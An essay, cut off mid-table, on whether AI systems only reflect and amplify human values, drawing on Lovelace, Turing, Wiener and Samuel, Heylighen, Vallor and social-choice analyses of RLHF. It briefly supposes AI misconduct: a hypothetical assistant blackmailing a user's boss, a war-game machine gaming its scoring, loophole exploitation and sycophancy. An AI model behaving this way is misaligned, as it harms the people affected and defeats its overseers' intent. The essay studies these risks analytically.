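# Whether AI systems reflect and reliably amplify human values

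## The claim that AI only reflects and amplifies people

Widely used artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and the agents that write software, get most of their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of the early training data is human writing, and human opinion steers part of the later training. Many people conclude that such a system is an aggregate, a single result that some rule computes from many people's contributions. On this view, it can give people back only what they already know and want, and a more capable system can only advance human values further. If more capable systems do serve human values by their nature, safety is mostly a matter of keeping them away from people with bad aims. Otherwise, developers have to train systems to serve those values and check that they continue to do so.

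In *Γαμινγκ the Algorithms*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), Haris Shekeris (2023) described language models as programs that take in input, combine other people's statements and produce output under fixed rules. Shekeris wrote that a model's answer to a malicious question reflects the user's desires, the coders' worries or the jumble of opinions in its training data. Shekeris compared the models to a mirror and a camera obscura, and concluded that nobody can hold a model accountable for bad output when people ask it bad questions. A commenter objected that the description also fits people, who also act on inputs under whatever rules govern their brains. If that is right, the description alone cannot show that a model makes no judgements of its own.

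*Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) summarises a hypothesis by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that a language model may simply mirror the intelligence of the person talking to it. Under this hypothesis, a conversation with the model could be used to assess the person. The philosopher Shannon Vallor also describes AI as a mirror.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of pictures on which much of modern image recognition is based, told Sara Frueh in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (2024) that AI is a tool and that tools "don't have independent values—their values are human values". The technology site TechRadar (2026) ran those words as its quote of the day and took them to mean that AI will reflect whatever values people instil in it through training or use. Li herself concluded in the interview that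 because the values are human, people must develop and govern the technology responsibly. She also said that AI can worsen bias between communities and feed disinformation, and that higher productivity "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity".

AI companies also speak of amplification, but as a goal. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it wanted artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans, to be "an amplifier of humanity", and warned that a misaligned superintelligent system could do the world grievous harm. Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) set out OpenAI's plan to build systems that help people "do more of what they choose", and added that this future "will not happen automatically". It also said that AI should not become "untethered" from people's goals, which implies that AI systems are not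 inherently tied to those goals.

### Four theses under one name

Someone who says that AI only reflects humanity may mean one of four things. The *origin thesis* is that everything in the system came from people. The *content thesis* is that its outputs express what people in general know and want. The *user thesis* is that its outputs follow the individual using it. The *amplification thesis* is that more capability means more of what people value.

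The reflection claim is that an AI system's outputs express only the knowledge and desires of the people who made, trained or use it. The content thesis and the user thesis are both forms of this claim. The amplifier claim, or amplification thesis, is that a more capable system brings about more of what people value, without shifting toward other ends.

None of these theses implies the others. A rumour comes entirely from people, but by the tenth retelling it may contain claims that none of the tellers believed or wanted, so human origin does not guarantee content that people endorse. A system that follows a swindler's instructions exactly satisfies the user thesis, but making it more capable brings about less of what most people value. Li separates the theses in her interview, affirming that the values in the tool are human but denying that the benefits follow automatically.

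Shekeris's formula joins three of them with the word "or". If a user asks a chatbot for help with a burglary and it refuses, the refusal reflects the developers' worries and goes against the user's desire. If it helps, the reverse is true. Because the formula fits both outcomes, it doesn't predict whose wishes will prevail when they conflict. That question matters in practice when something goes wrong, as in the dispute over who is responsible for images that users asked the chatbot Grok to make.

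### How developers make a current model

Whether an AI system's contents come from people depends on what goes into it, and people's role in this varies greatly between stages of training.

Developers and the workers they hire first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful content. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In *pretraining*, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token the probability p, training reduces −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Repeating this for weeks or months, on tens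 of thousands of specialised chips or more, produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text.

People supply the text at this stage and decide what stays in. The algorithm then finds the internal patterns the model uses to predict that text, without anyone writing them. The model is trained to predict a fraudster's letter in the same way as a judge's ruling, whether or not anyone approves of them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed that developers should ideally treat such text only as information about the world, and ask people questions to sort the good patterns from the bad.

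Before any such sorting, developers usually train the model further on sample answers that show it how to behave as an assistant. People write some of these samples, but a growing share comes from other models. Developers generate synthetic data with algorithms and simulations, or they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which has sometimes taken as few as 1,000 examples. Such data still derives from human writing, through one or more intermediate steps.

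Next comes reinforcement learning, which means training a model to raise a number, the reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the number derives from people's opinions, by the following route. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, in such a way that the scores account for the choices people made. A common rule for doing this is

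P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Human judgement enters RLHF through raters' comparisons of answers and through the instructions developers give those raters. A reward model then scores the main model's answers in place of the raters, including many answers that no person has seen. The main model therefore learns to satisfy a prediction of what raters would choose, pooled over raters who may have disagreed. Irving and Askell also point out that a system trained on human judgements may have no way to distinguish the true answer from the answer people call best.

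A more recent method uses *checkable rewards*. The model gets a mathematical problem or a programming task and makes many attempts, often writing out long reasoning before the answer. A program then checks each attempt by comparing the answer with the known solution, running the code against tests, or passing the proof to a proof checker. Training makes the attempts that passed more likely. This method has done much to create the "reasoning" systems, which have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

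People choose the problems for this training and write the checker, and the model has learned from human text before the training starts. But no person ranks the attempts or approves the reasoning. The training strengthens any pattern of reasoning that leads to a pass, whether or not anyone has ever reasoned that way. This includes wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

People contribute again once the model is in use. Developers add instructions, filters and tools, and the user types a request. An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, also takes in material its user did not choose, such as web pages and the results of programs it has just run. Developers may then use what they learn from the model's use in further training.

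### Reaction, preference and value

The word "want" in the reflection claim covers at least three things, which can differ even within one person, as in the case of someone choosing a holiday. Scrolling on their phone, they stop at a photograph of a beach and tap it. That tap is a *reaction*, what a person responds to at once. A friend then asks whether they would rather go to Alaska or Bali, and they pick Bali because they mind heat less than cold. That is a *preference*, what a person chooses when comparing options. Over the following week they think about what they want from the time off. Their father has been ill and lives two hours away by train, and they conclude that being with him matters more to them than the weather. That is a *value*, what a person believes matters after reflection.

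Irving and Askell also use a choice between Alaska and Bali to show how preferences change with information. In their example, an assistant helps someone decide by setting out arguments on each side. The traveller prefers Bali, switches to Alaska on learning that their passport will not arrive in time, and switches back on learning that an expedited one takes two weeks, though what they care about has not changed. Irving and Askell therefore define human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, once reflection has corrected it. They expect people's direct answers to questions to come mostly from fast, intuitive judgement, whereas developers would like slow deliberation to play a part.

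Training methods draw on these three sources unequally. Reactions are the easiest to record, since every click and like leaves a trace. Irving and Askell cite news feeds that train on clicks and likes as an existing case where the training signal doesn't match what people deliberately prefer. RLHF collects preferences, or something between a reaction and a preference when the rater is in a hurry. No one can measure values directly, so developers have to infer them from reactions and preferences. The usual vocabulary hides this inference. In slides on how it develops its models, OpenAI (2023) described the later stages of training as aligning a model to "human values and preferences", as though the two were a single target.

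### The argument and what it needs

People seldom spell out the reasoning that leads from human data to the amplifier claim. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. All the inputs to an AI system are human.
2. A system can only recombine its inputs.
3. So its outputs express human knowledge and human desires.
4. So greater power extends the reach of that knowledge and those desires without changing their direction.
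5. So AI is a reliable amplifier of human values.

The premise that all inputs are human depends on what counts as a human input, and the argument has to use the same sense throughout. If it means something that a person wrote, said or chose, the premise fits pretraining text fairly well but fits a proof checker's verdict badly, because nobody decided that this particular proof should pass. A defender could count the verdict as human because a person wrote the checker. But a thermometer reading is also human in that sense, and people learn new things from thermometers. The wider sense therefore keeps the premise true but removes the reason for thinking that human inputs contain only what people already know.

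The word "recombine" has the same problem. Every English book rearranges 26 letters and every proof rearranges symbols and rules, so in a weak sense the premise is true but rules out almost nothing. The rest of the argument needs a much stronger premise, that a system's outputs stay within what people have already worked out or wanted. Erich Grunewald's *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) makes this complaint about descriptions of language models as "just" pattern matchers or "just" autocomplete. It grants that the descriptions have some truth but objects that they bring in unproved corollaries, such as that the models cannot cope with cases unlike their training data. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) likewise argues that the label "just next-token predictors" needs more justification than its users give it. These objections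 don't show that a model does go beyond its inputs, only that evidence is needed to settle whether the word "just" is warranted.

Inferring that AI expresses human desires because it recombines human writing assumes that desires survive recombination. A kidnapper who cuts a ransom note out of newspapers uses only the newspapers' words, but the note does not express any journalist's desires. Much human writing also describes desires without expressing them, as in novels, court reports and warnings about fraud. When people want opposite things, one output cannot express all their desires. Some rule has to determine whose desires count and how much, and the inference holds only if that rule produces something people would recognise as their own.

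Greater power leaves a system's direction unchanged only if what the system pursues agrees with what people want at every level of power, not just the level where someone last checked. This is most plausible for a system that learns its skills by copying people, because its skills and aims then have the same source and it can do only what people have already found a way to do. It is less plausible when skill comes from trial and error against a checker, because such training can make a system much better at getting results without adding information about which results people would welcome. Irving and Askell describe a third possibility, in which the effect depends on the human judge. They expect that one training method, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, would remove a strong judge's errors and enlarge a weak judge's biases. They offer this as an intuition, not a finding, but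 it illustrates how a process could amplify human judgement faithfully and still make matters worse.

Finally, the conclusion depends on the word "reliable". A reliable amplifier keeps ranking outcomes as people would on reflection, even in new situations and as it becomes more capable. It can exaggerate how much better one outcome is than another, but it is not reliable if it reverses their order, however much good it does elsewhere. By requiring reflection, the definition also separates values from desires, which the numbered argument does not do. A machine that perfectly amplified people's reactions would give the traveller in the example more and more photographs of beaches.

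"On reflection" is the hardest part of the definition to make precise. Irving and Askell take it to mean the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, as much time to think as they wanted, and help overcoming their biases, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They doubt whether this is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning plays a limited role. They also expect that individuals and cultures would still disagree after such reflection. A reliable amplifier therefore has to preserve only a partial ranking, since there is no common order where reflective people would still be divided. In those cases, Irving and Askell would have the system choose something reasonable on either view, hand the question back to people, or do nothing.

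The clause about new situations and greater capability is there because a faulty ranking can look sound for a long time. For example, a booking assistant might rank trips by how attractive their photographs are. Among ten trips picked out by a travel agent, those with the prettiest pictures may well be the ones travellers would enjoy most, and a test on those ten would show close agreement. But if the assistant can search every listing in the world and produce its own pictures, its top choice will be the trip with the most flattering images, which may not be a place anyone would want to go. The rule is the same in both cases, but the larger set of options is enough to make its ranking differ from what travellers want.

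## Human origin and the limits it sets on a machine's output

The idea that a machine can give back only what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed to run on punched cards. In their most quoted passage, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She expected it to help people use what they already knew.

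In the same notes, Lovelace pointed out that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as someone knew the series of operations. She thought this might prove immensely valuable, because some quantities that science needed took too much time, labour and money to compute by hand. One of her examples was the Moon's motion. Of about 295 numbers describing disturbances in it, the published calculations agreed exactly on only 101 and differed on the sign of fourteen. She attributed most errors of this kind to faulty calculation, which the engine would avoid.

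Lovelace's last note contains a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. Twenty-five operation cards are enough to compute any number in the sequence. The cards and the starting data fully determine the sequence, so in that sense the engine adds nothing. But a person who has the cards does not know the hundredth number until it is computed. Lovelace's limit requires people to know the method, but not the result.

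In a paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. Lovelace had seen no evidence for such a machine, but she had not shown that it was impossible to build. Turing also answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

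Others held that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. This reply is weak on its own, because such surprises seem to show Turing's carelessness rather than anything about the machine. His account of his opponents' mistake is more convincing. He thought they were assuming that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. People often find this assumption useful, he wrote, and forget that it is false.

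Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. He noted that if the teacher could communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts, for example, carry at most a thousand bits. Any further information in the pupil must have come from its original design or from what it encountered while trying things out.

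### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, was based on a lecture he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. He began it with a popular attitude that he wanted readers to reject entirely. Many people, he wrote, assume that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and take this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like.

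His main evidence was programs that learned to play checkers, the best known of which Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives each legal move a score, such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board) + …

and plays the move with the highest score. The programmer fixes the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and the machine's play seems rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games, and works out which weights would best have matched the games that ended in a win. It then plays on with those. According to Wiener, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and opponents found originality both in their tactics and in the weights they settled on. He concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

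Samuel gave his program the rules, the features to score, the aim of winning and the method for adjusting the weights. The memorial article *Arthur Samuel* adds that he also used volumes of games annotated to separate good moves from bad. The program also learned from its wins and losses, including some against itself, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Beating Samuel does not prove that the program contained new knowledge, because a machine can win just by calculating more moves without error. The learned weights are better evidence, since no person had chosen them.

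Samuel's choices did limit his program. Wiener found such machines clumsy in the endgame because they applied one strategy to every stage of play, and experienced players complained that Samuel's program had no "deep objective". But these limits came from the program's particular design. Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues began in 1989, was also made by humans and soon played at world-champion level. IBM presented the 1962 opponent of Samuel's program, Robert Nealey, as a former Connecticut champion, but Nealey did not win that title until 1966, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. This correction does not affect Wiener's argument, which predates the game and requires only a program that outplayed its author.

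Wiener also argued that machines may act too fast for people to control them. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. A driver with good brakes still hits the wall if the warning comes too late. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The owner could switch it off at any time, but goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

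Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought it likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, in which people decide what counts as winning. If their scoring did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. This could happen even though every input, including the scoring, came from people. Later formal work on badly chosen rewards has made this danger precise.

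Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The machine's apparent intentions, he wrote, are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer has also specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

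Samuel's claim was about where a machine's aims come from. He can hardly have meant that a programmer foresees every move, since he had lost to his own program. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He kept to his claim nearly twenty years later, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's. There, Samuel (1981) picked out a line in which Wiener had traced the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will. Samuel thought this still held, though computers had become far more powerful, and he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

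Wiener had not given up that earlier view as completely as Samuel believed. When U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked him whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely such a danger, essentially one of "intellectual laziness". The war machine in his *Science* article has no will either, and does exactly what its scoring rewards. Both men therefore traced the danger to human error, but only Samuel found this reassuring.

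### Consequences that nobody knew or wanted

Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because a result can follow from what people supplied and still be something they neither knew nor wanted. An example from logic shows how. In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from a few basic laws. One of them implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. The condition "is a planet", for instance, gives the collection of all planets. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the condition "is not a member of itself". If R is the collection of things that meet it, the trouble follows quickly:

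1. By Frege's law, any thing x is a member of R exactly when x is not a member of x.
2. R is itself a thing, so R can take the place of x.
3. Therefore R is a member of R exactly when R is not a member of R.

The last line is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2. Russell derived it using only what Frege had supplied. Frege had worked with the law for years without knowing that the contradiction was there, and he did not want it, since the second volume of his book was already at the printer.

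In Samuel's terms, the contradiction does derive from Frege's laws by Frege's own rules, but nobody would say Frege intended it. A person can want something without wanting all that follows from it, as a patient who wants an operation does not want the scar. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" obscures this difference. A checkers program that gives up one piece to capture two and a war machine that lets the capital burn for points are both following aims that people specified. The checkers programmer would approve of the sacrifice on seeing it, but the people who wrote the war machine's scoring would be horrified by what it did.

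More care in advance would catch some of these cases, but no method can catch them all. In 1936, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. Wiener made a related point in *God and Golem, Inc.* by asking how the contest between God and the Devil in the Book of Job can be real when God created the Devil and seems to have given him all his powers. He answered that it is real only if God is less than all-powerful. Programmers are certainly not all-powerful, so a programmer can really lose a game of checkers to his own program.

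So Samuel's argument supports the origin thesis but not the content thesis. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and recent AI proofs in mathematics are stronger examples of results that nobody had known. Some writers who stress human origins today do not find them reassuring. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that all AI involves human cognition "no matter what", but that this involvement can take the form of displacing human mental work, which Guest classes as harmful.

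### Acquired preferences

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives the fullest recent defence of something like Samuel's position. Samuel appealed to the human will, whereas Heylighen explains the origin of goals biologically. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself. Natural selection removed the organisms that did this badly, and the survivors have inner mechanisms that rule out a fatal choice before it can kill them. An animal that tastes a bitter berry, for example, spits it out before the poison can act. Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, and regards them as the origin of values.

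A language model has no such process to keep going. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. It produces answers for people, and any goal it forms is subordinate to one a user has set. Developers and customers select models for usefulness, not for the ability to survive alone. In Heylighen's terms, a model therefore has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", and nothing in the way people make it would give it a wish to dominate them.

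Heylighen also explains why these acquired preferences should mostly be decent. Authors tend to write what their readers find acceptable, so a model that predicts their writing will tend to do the same. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly add something like "evil". Heylighen applies the same reasoning to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He argues that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

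Heylighen also argues that language models use values absorbed from human text to narrow their options. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible versions. No computer could compare them all by a single measure of success, so a working system has to narrow them down first.

This improves on Samuel because it gives a reason to expect a machine to derive steps that people can accept. The machine works from the goal and a broad sense of what is reasonable, whereas Wiener's war machine had only the scoring. But the argument from search size shows only that a system needs some way to narrow its options, which need not come from human values. Samuel's program did it by counting pieces and mobility, which have no moral content. There is also less reason to expect acceptable steps when developers reward results instead of imitation. Heylighen himself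 writes that reinforcement learning repeats whatever has succeeded, and that strong pressure to maximise one measure would lead a system to exploit loopholes.

Whether a preference is acquired or inherent also matters less than it may seem. A guard dog that learned to attack strangers entirely from its trainer may still bite the postman. Heylighen allows for such cases, and imagines an assistant that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs by training the model to refuse them, but grants that people may get around these guardrails. On his account, then, developers still have to make sure that a model applies human values well, because its human origin does not ensure this.

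### People as products of their inputs

Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching can also support the objection that the argument from human origin proves too much. Genes, upbringing, schooling and experience form every human mind, and nobody chooses their own. If a system that gets all its inputs from elsewhere could express only the knowledge and desires of those who supplied them, a physicist could express only what teachers already knew or textbooks already contained, and a daughter who left her parents' religion would be carrying out her parents' wishes. Both conclusions are false, so the source of a system's inputs cannot, as a general rule, determine what its outputs express.

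Samuel's letter already contains one reply, that people have a will and machines do not. He treated the alternative, that human action is mechanical too, as plainly absurd, though many philosophers and scientists accept some version of it. Even if he was right, his reply answers only half of the objection. A will might explain how the daughter can reject what her parents taught her, but not how the physicist comes to know something that no teacher knew. The physicist does that by working out consequences and checking them against the world, and a machine can do some of this.

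Heylighen's account gives the defender a stronger argument. People do not get all their inputs from other people. They are born with drives that evolution gave them, and through their bodies they experience the world directly and can discover that their teachers were wrong. A language model trained only on text differs because it took over knowledge that others had drawn from the world over thousands of years. But the defence now depends on the inputs being human, and Samuel's program could already learn from who won, as well as from human opinion. Heylighen also accepts that neural networks can find patterns in real-world data that people have missed, such as molecular factors behind different cancers.

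A defender could instead accept the comparison and say that people, too, only recombine what they receive. But human recombination has produced both general relativity and nerve gas, so a machine under the same limit could produce things as new and as far from what its teachers wanted. The objection does not show that any particular machine is original, since a parrot that only repeats what it hears is also a product of its inputs.

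### The evolution analogy

Another objection is that even if people choose everything a machine is trained on and rewarded for, selecting for one thing may not produce a system that wants that thing. Over billions of years, for example, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but most people do not set out to have as many descendants as possible. They want sweet food, sex, company and standing, which tended to go along with having descendants in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Now that conditions have changed, people use contraception and sweeten their drinks with substances that contain almost no calories.

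Turing compared educating a machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. In this comparison, the reward corresponds to reproductive fitness, and the trained system's aims correspond to human desires. Developers might choose a reward carefully and still get a system whose aims only coincided with that reward during training. People have little reason to regret their own departure from fitness, because they judge it by the desires they have, but developers would have good reason to regret a machine's departure from the aims they had tried to give it.

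Heylighen describes the same process in organisms but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He accepts that vicarious selectors are imperfect stand-ins for fitness. An animal may, for example, eat a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. But he argues that selection weeds out organisms that keep making such mistakes and has added layers of mechanisms to catch them. This kind of correction works through deaths over many generations, and only if conditions last long enough. Reliable contraception spread within a few generations, too fast for selection to correct for it. Wiener's point about war also applies, since nobody could let a machine learn from a long series of catastrophes.

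Heylighen also stresses that selection made animals compete for resources, whereas developers select AI for serving its users, which makes it "the opposite of selfish". This is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to want power simply because animals do, but the analogy needs only a gap between what the selection rewards and what the resulting system does. Heylighen himself describes such a gap when he writes that selection for satisfying users has made models sycophantic, and that chatbots have drawn some people further into delusion.

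Developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. Turing expected an experimenter to work faster than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. Heylighen adds that developers watch models more closely than anyone watches people, and can retrain a model that keeps making the same mistake. These are strong reasons to think that the gap could be smaller in AI than in evolution. Its size depends on whether developers find the faults in time, however, and Turing also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine. The human case is a single example, so it shows that such a gap is possible but not how often to expect one.

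Language models have learned from countless descriptions of what people want, whereas early animals could know nothing about fitness. But this knowledge may not be enough to give models human values. People have known about natural selection since Darwin, and very few have responded by trying to have as many descendants as they can. Learning what shaped their desires did not change them. Models may differ from people here, because the same training gives them both their knowledge and their preferences, and Heylighen argues that the two cannot be separated in a language model. Only the behaviour of actual models can show whether he is right.

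## What a trained model aggregates, and whose values come out

Even if a model is an aggregate of what people have written and chosen, there are many ways to aggregate. If ten colleagues share an office, and six want it at 19 degrees and four at 24, the average is 21, a temperature nobody asked for. A majority vote gives 19, and taking turns gives 19 on six days out of ten and 24 on the other four. The ten preferences don't determine which rule to use, so whoever controls the thermostat has to choose one. That person also has to decide whether to include the night cleaners, and whether to give more weight to someone who is there all week than to someone who comes in only on Tuesdays.

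Developers of language models make the same choices, often without describing them that way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that a loss function, the quantity that training reduces, acts as an implicit rule for combining people's views. Pretraining and preference training use different loss functions, so they combine those views differently.

### The many voices in pretraining text

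Pretraining averages its loss, −log p, over every token in the text. Suppose that many texts contain the same unfinished sentence about a new bypass, and that the next word is "good" in 70% of them and "bad" in the rest. If the model gives "good" the probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.76 when q is 0.9, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the actual proportions. If the base model finishes the sentence many times, it writes "good" about seven times in ten and "bad" about three times, which is closer to what a crowd of writers would produce than to an average opinion. The surrounding text also shifts the odds, making "good" more likely in a haulage firm's letter and less likely in a birdwatchers' newsletter.

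Operators choose a setting called temperature after training. It can keep some writers' word choices out of the output without any change to the training or the people behind it. At temperature one, the system picks each token with the probability the model gave it. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so it writes "good" every time and never the words the other 30% of writers used.

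The proportions are also of text, not people. Every token counts equally, so a person's influence depends on how much of their writing the developers collected. If five of a village's thousand residents write most of the forum posts about a bypass, a model trained on the forum mostly reflects what those five think. People have little influence if they write little, or write only in private messages or in a language with few websites. Developers change people's influence again when they filter the text, and removing duplicates reduces the influence of whatever people copied most.

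### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, markets, bureaucracies and elections. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know and want into one number. A builder who sees that copper has become expensive can use less of it without knowing why the price rose. The price is a useful summary, but nobody can recover all the underlying facts from it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws, through the model, on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

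This supports the idea that a model's knowledge comes from people, but it is only weak evidence that its values do too. The price of petrol sums up millions of free choices, yet it leaves out the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax, even though many buyers may care a great deal about that harm. Farrell and his co-authors, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, give the example of central banks before 2008, which relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability that led to the financial crisis was building.

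Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be generally most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, which could make culture more uniform. They think the opposite could also happen if people use models to find connections that no individual could see, or have models with different perspectives debate each other. Their comparison fits pretraining best. It fits training with checkable rewards less well, because a test result adds information that does not summarise anyone's writing.

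### Vallor's and Xiang's mirrors

Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror to warn people about it. In an interview with New Humanist (2024), she likened the training data to light and the algorithm to the mirror's surface, whose properties determine how the light is reflected. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *The AI Mirror* (2024), she pointed out that a mirror can reflect only the light that reaches it. She said the data over-represent men, English speakers, the wealthy and the Global North, and leave out billions of people. She also said that no algorithm is neutral, because developers choose what it magnifies and what it excludes.

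Vallor also complains that AI reflects the past. Technology and Society's *Book Review* quotes her description of AI tools as mirrors "narrowly reflecting only the dominant statistical patterns in our data history". One of her examples is a hiring program that Amazon built hoping to avoid its recruiters' biases. The program learned from the company's past decisions, and it marked down a woman's CV for mentioning that she had been president of a women's chess club. It reproduced human choices well enough, but Amazon was trying to stop making those choices. Even a complete record of past behaviour can differ from people's values, because people sometimes regret what they did.

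Vallor excludes systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and limits her comparison to models of human speech, thought and action. She told New Humanist that these models only ever mirror common patterns. As evidence, she said that some of them proposed many needless crossings for a person who only had to take a goat over a river, apparently because they were copying a famous harder puzzle. Recent AI proofs in mathematics count against such a sweeping claim. Her argument about values does not depend on it, since a system may reason well and still take its aims from a partial and dated record.

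Better data would correct some of these distortions. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) describes StreetBump, an app that found potholes in Boston using the motion sensors in people's phones. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app under-counted the potholes on their streets. More phones would have solved that problem. But Xiang, who leads AI ethics at Sony, argues that even a model that mirrored society perfectly would reflect its injustices, and that developers would still have to decide what a fair model should do.

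She supports this with a mathematical result about conflicting definitions of fairness. Suppose a model predicts who will repay a loan. One definition requires that a score of 80% means an 80% chance of repayment in every group. Another requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among those who would not. When the groups repay at different rates, no model can meet both requirements unless its predictions are perfect. Somebody has to decide which requirement to meet, and more accurate data will not settle that decision.

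### How preference training counts votes

Preference training adds an explicit vote. RLHF commonly turns reward scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality and that disagreement is noise around it. But raters may disagree because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the model is fitted to such a mixed group, its scores rank answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each rival, added up across all rivals.

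*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the formula must predict each answer's total wins across all its rivals correctly, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

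| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

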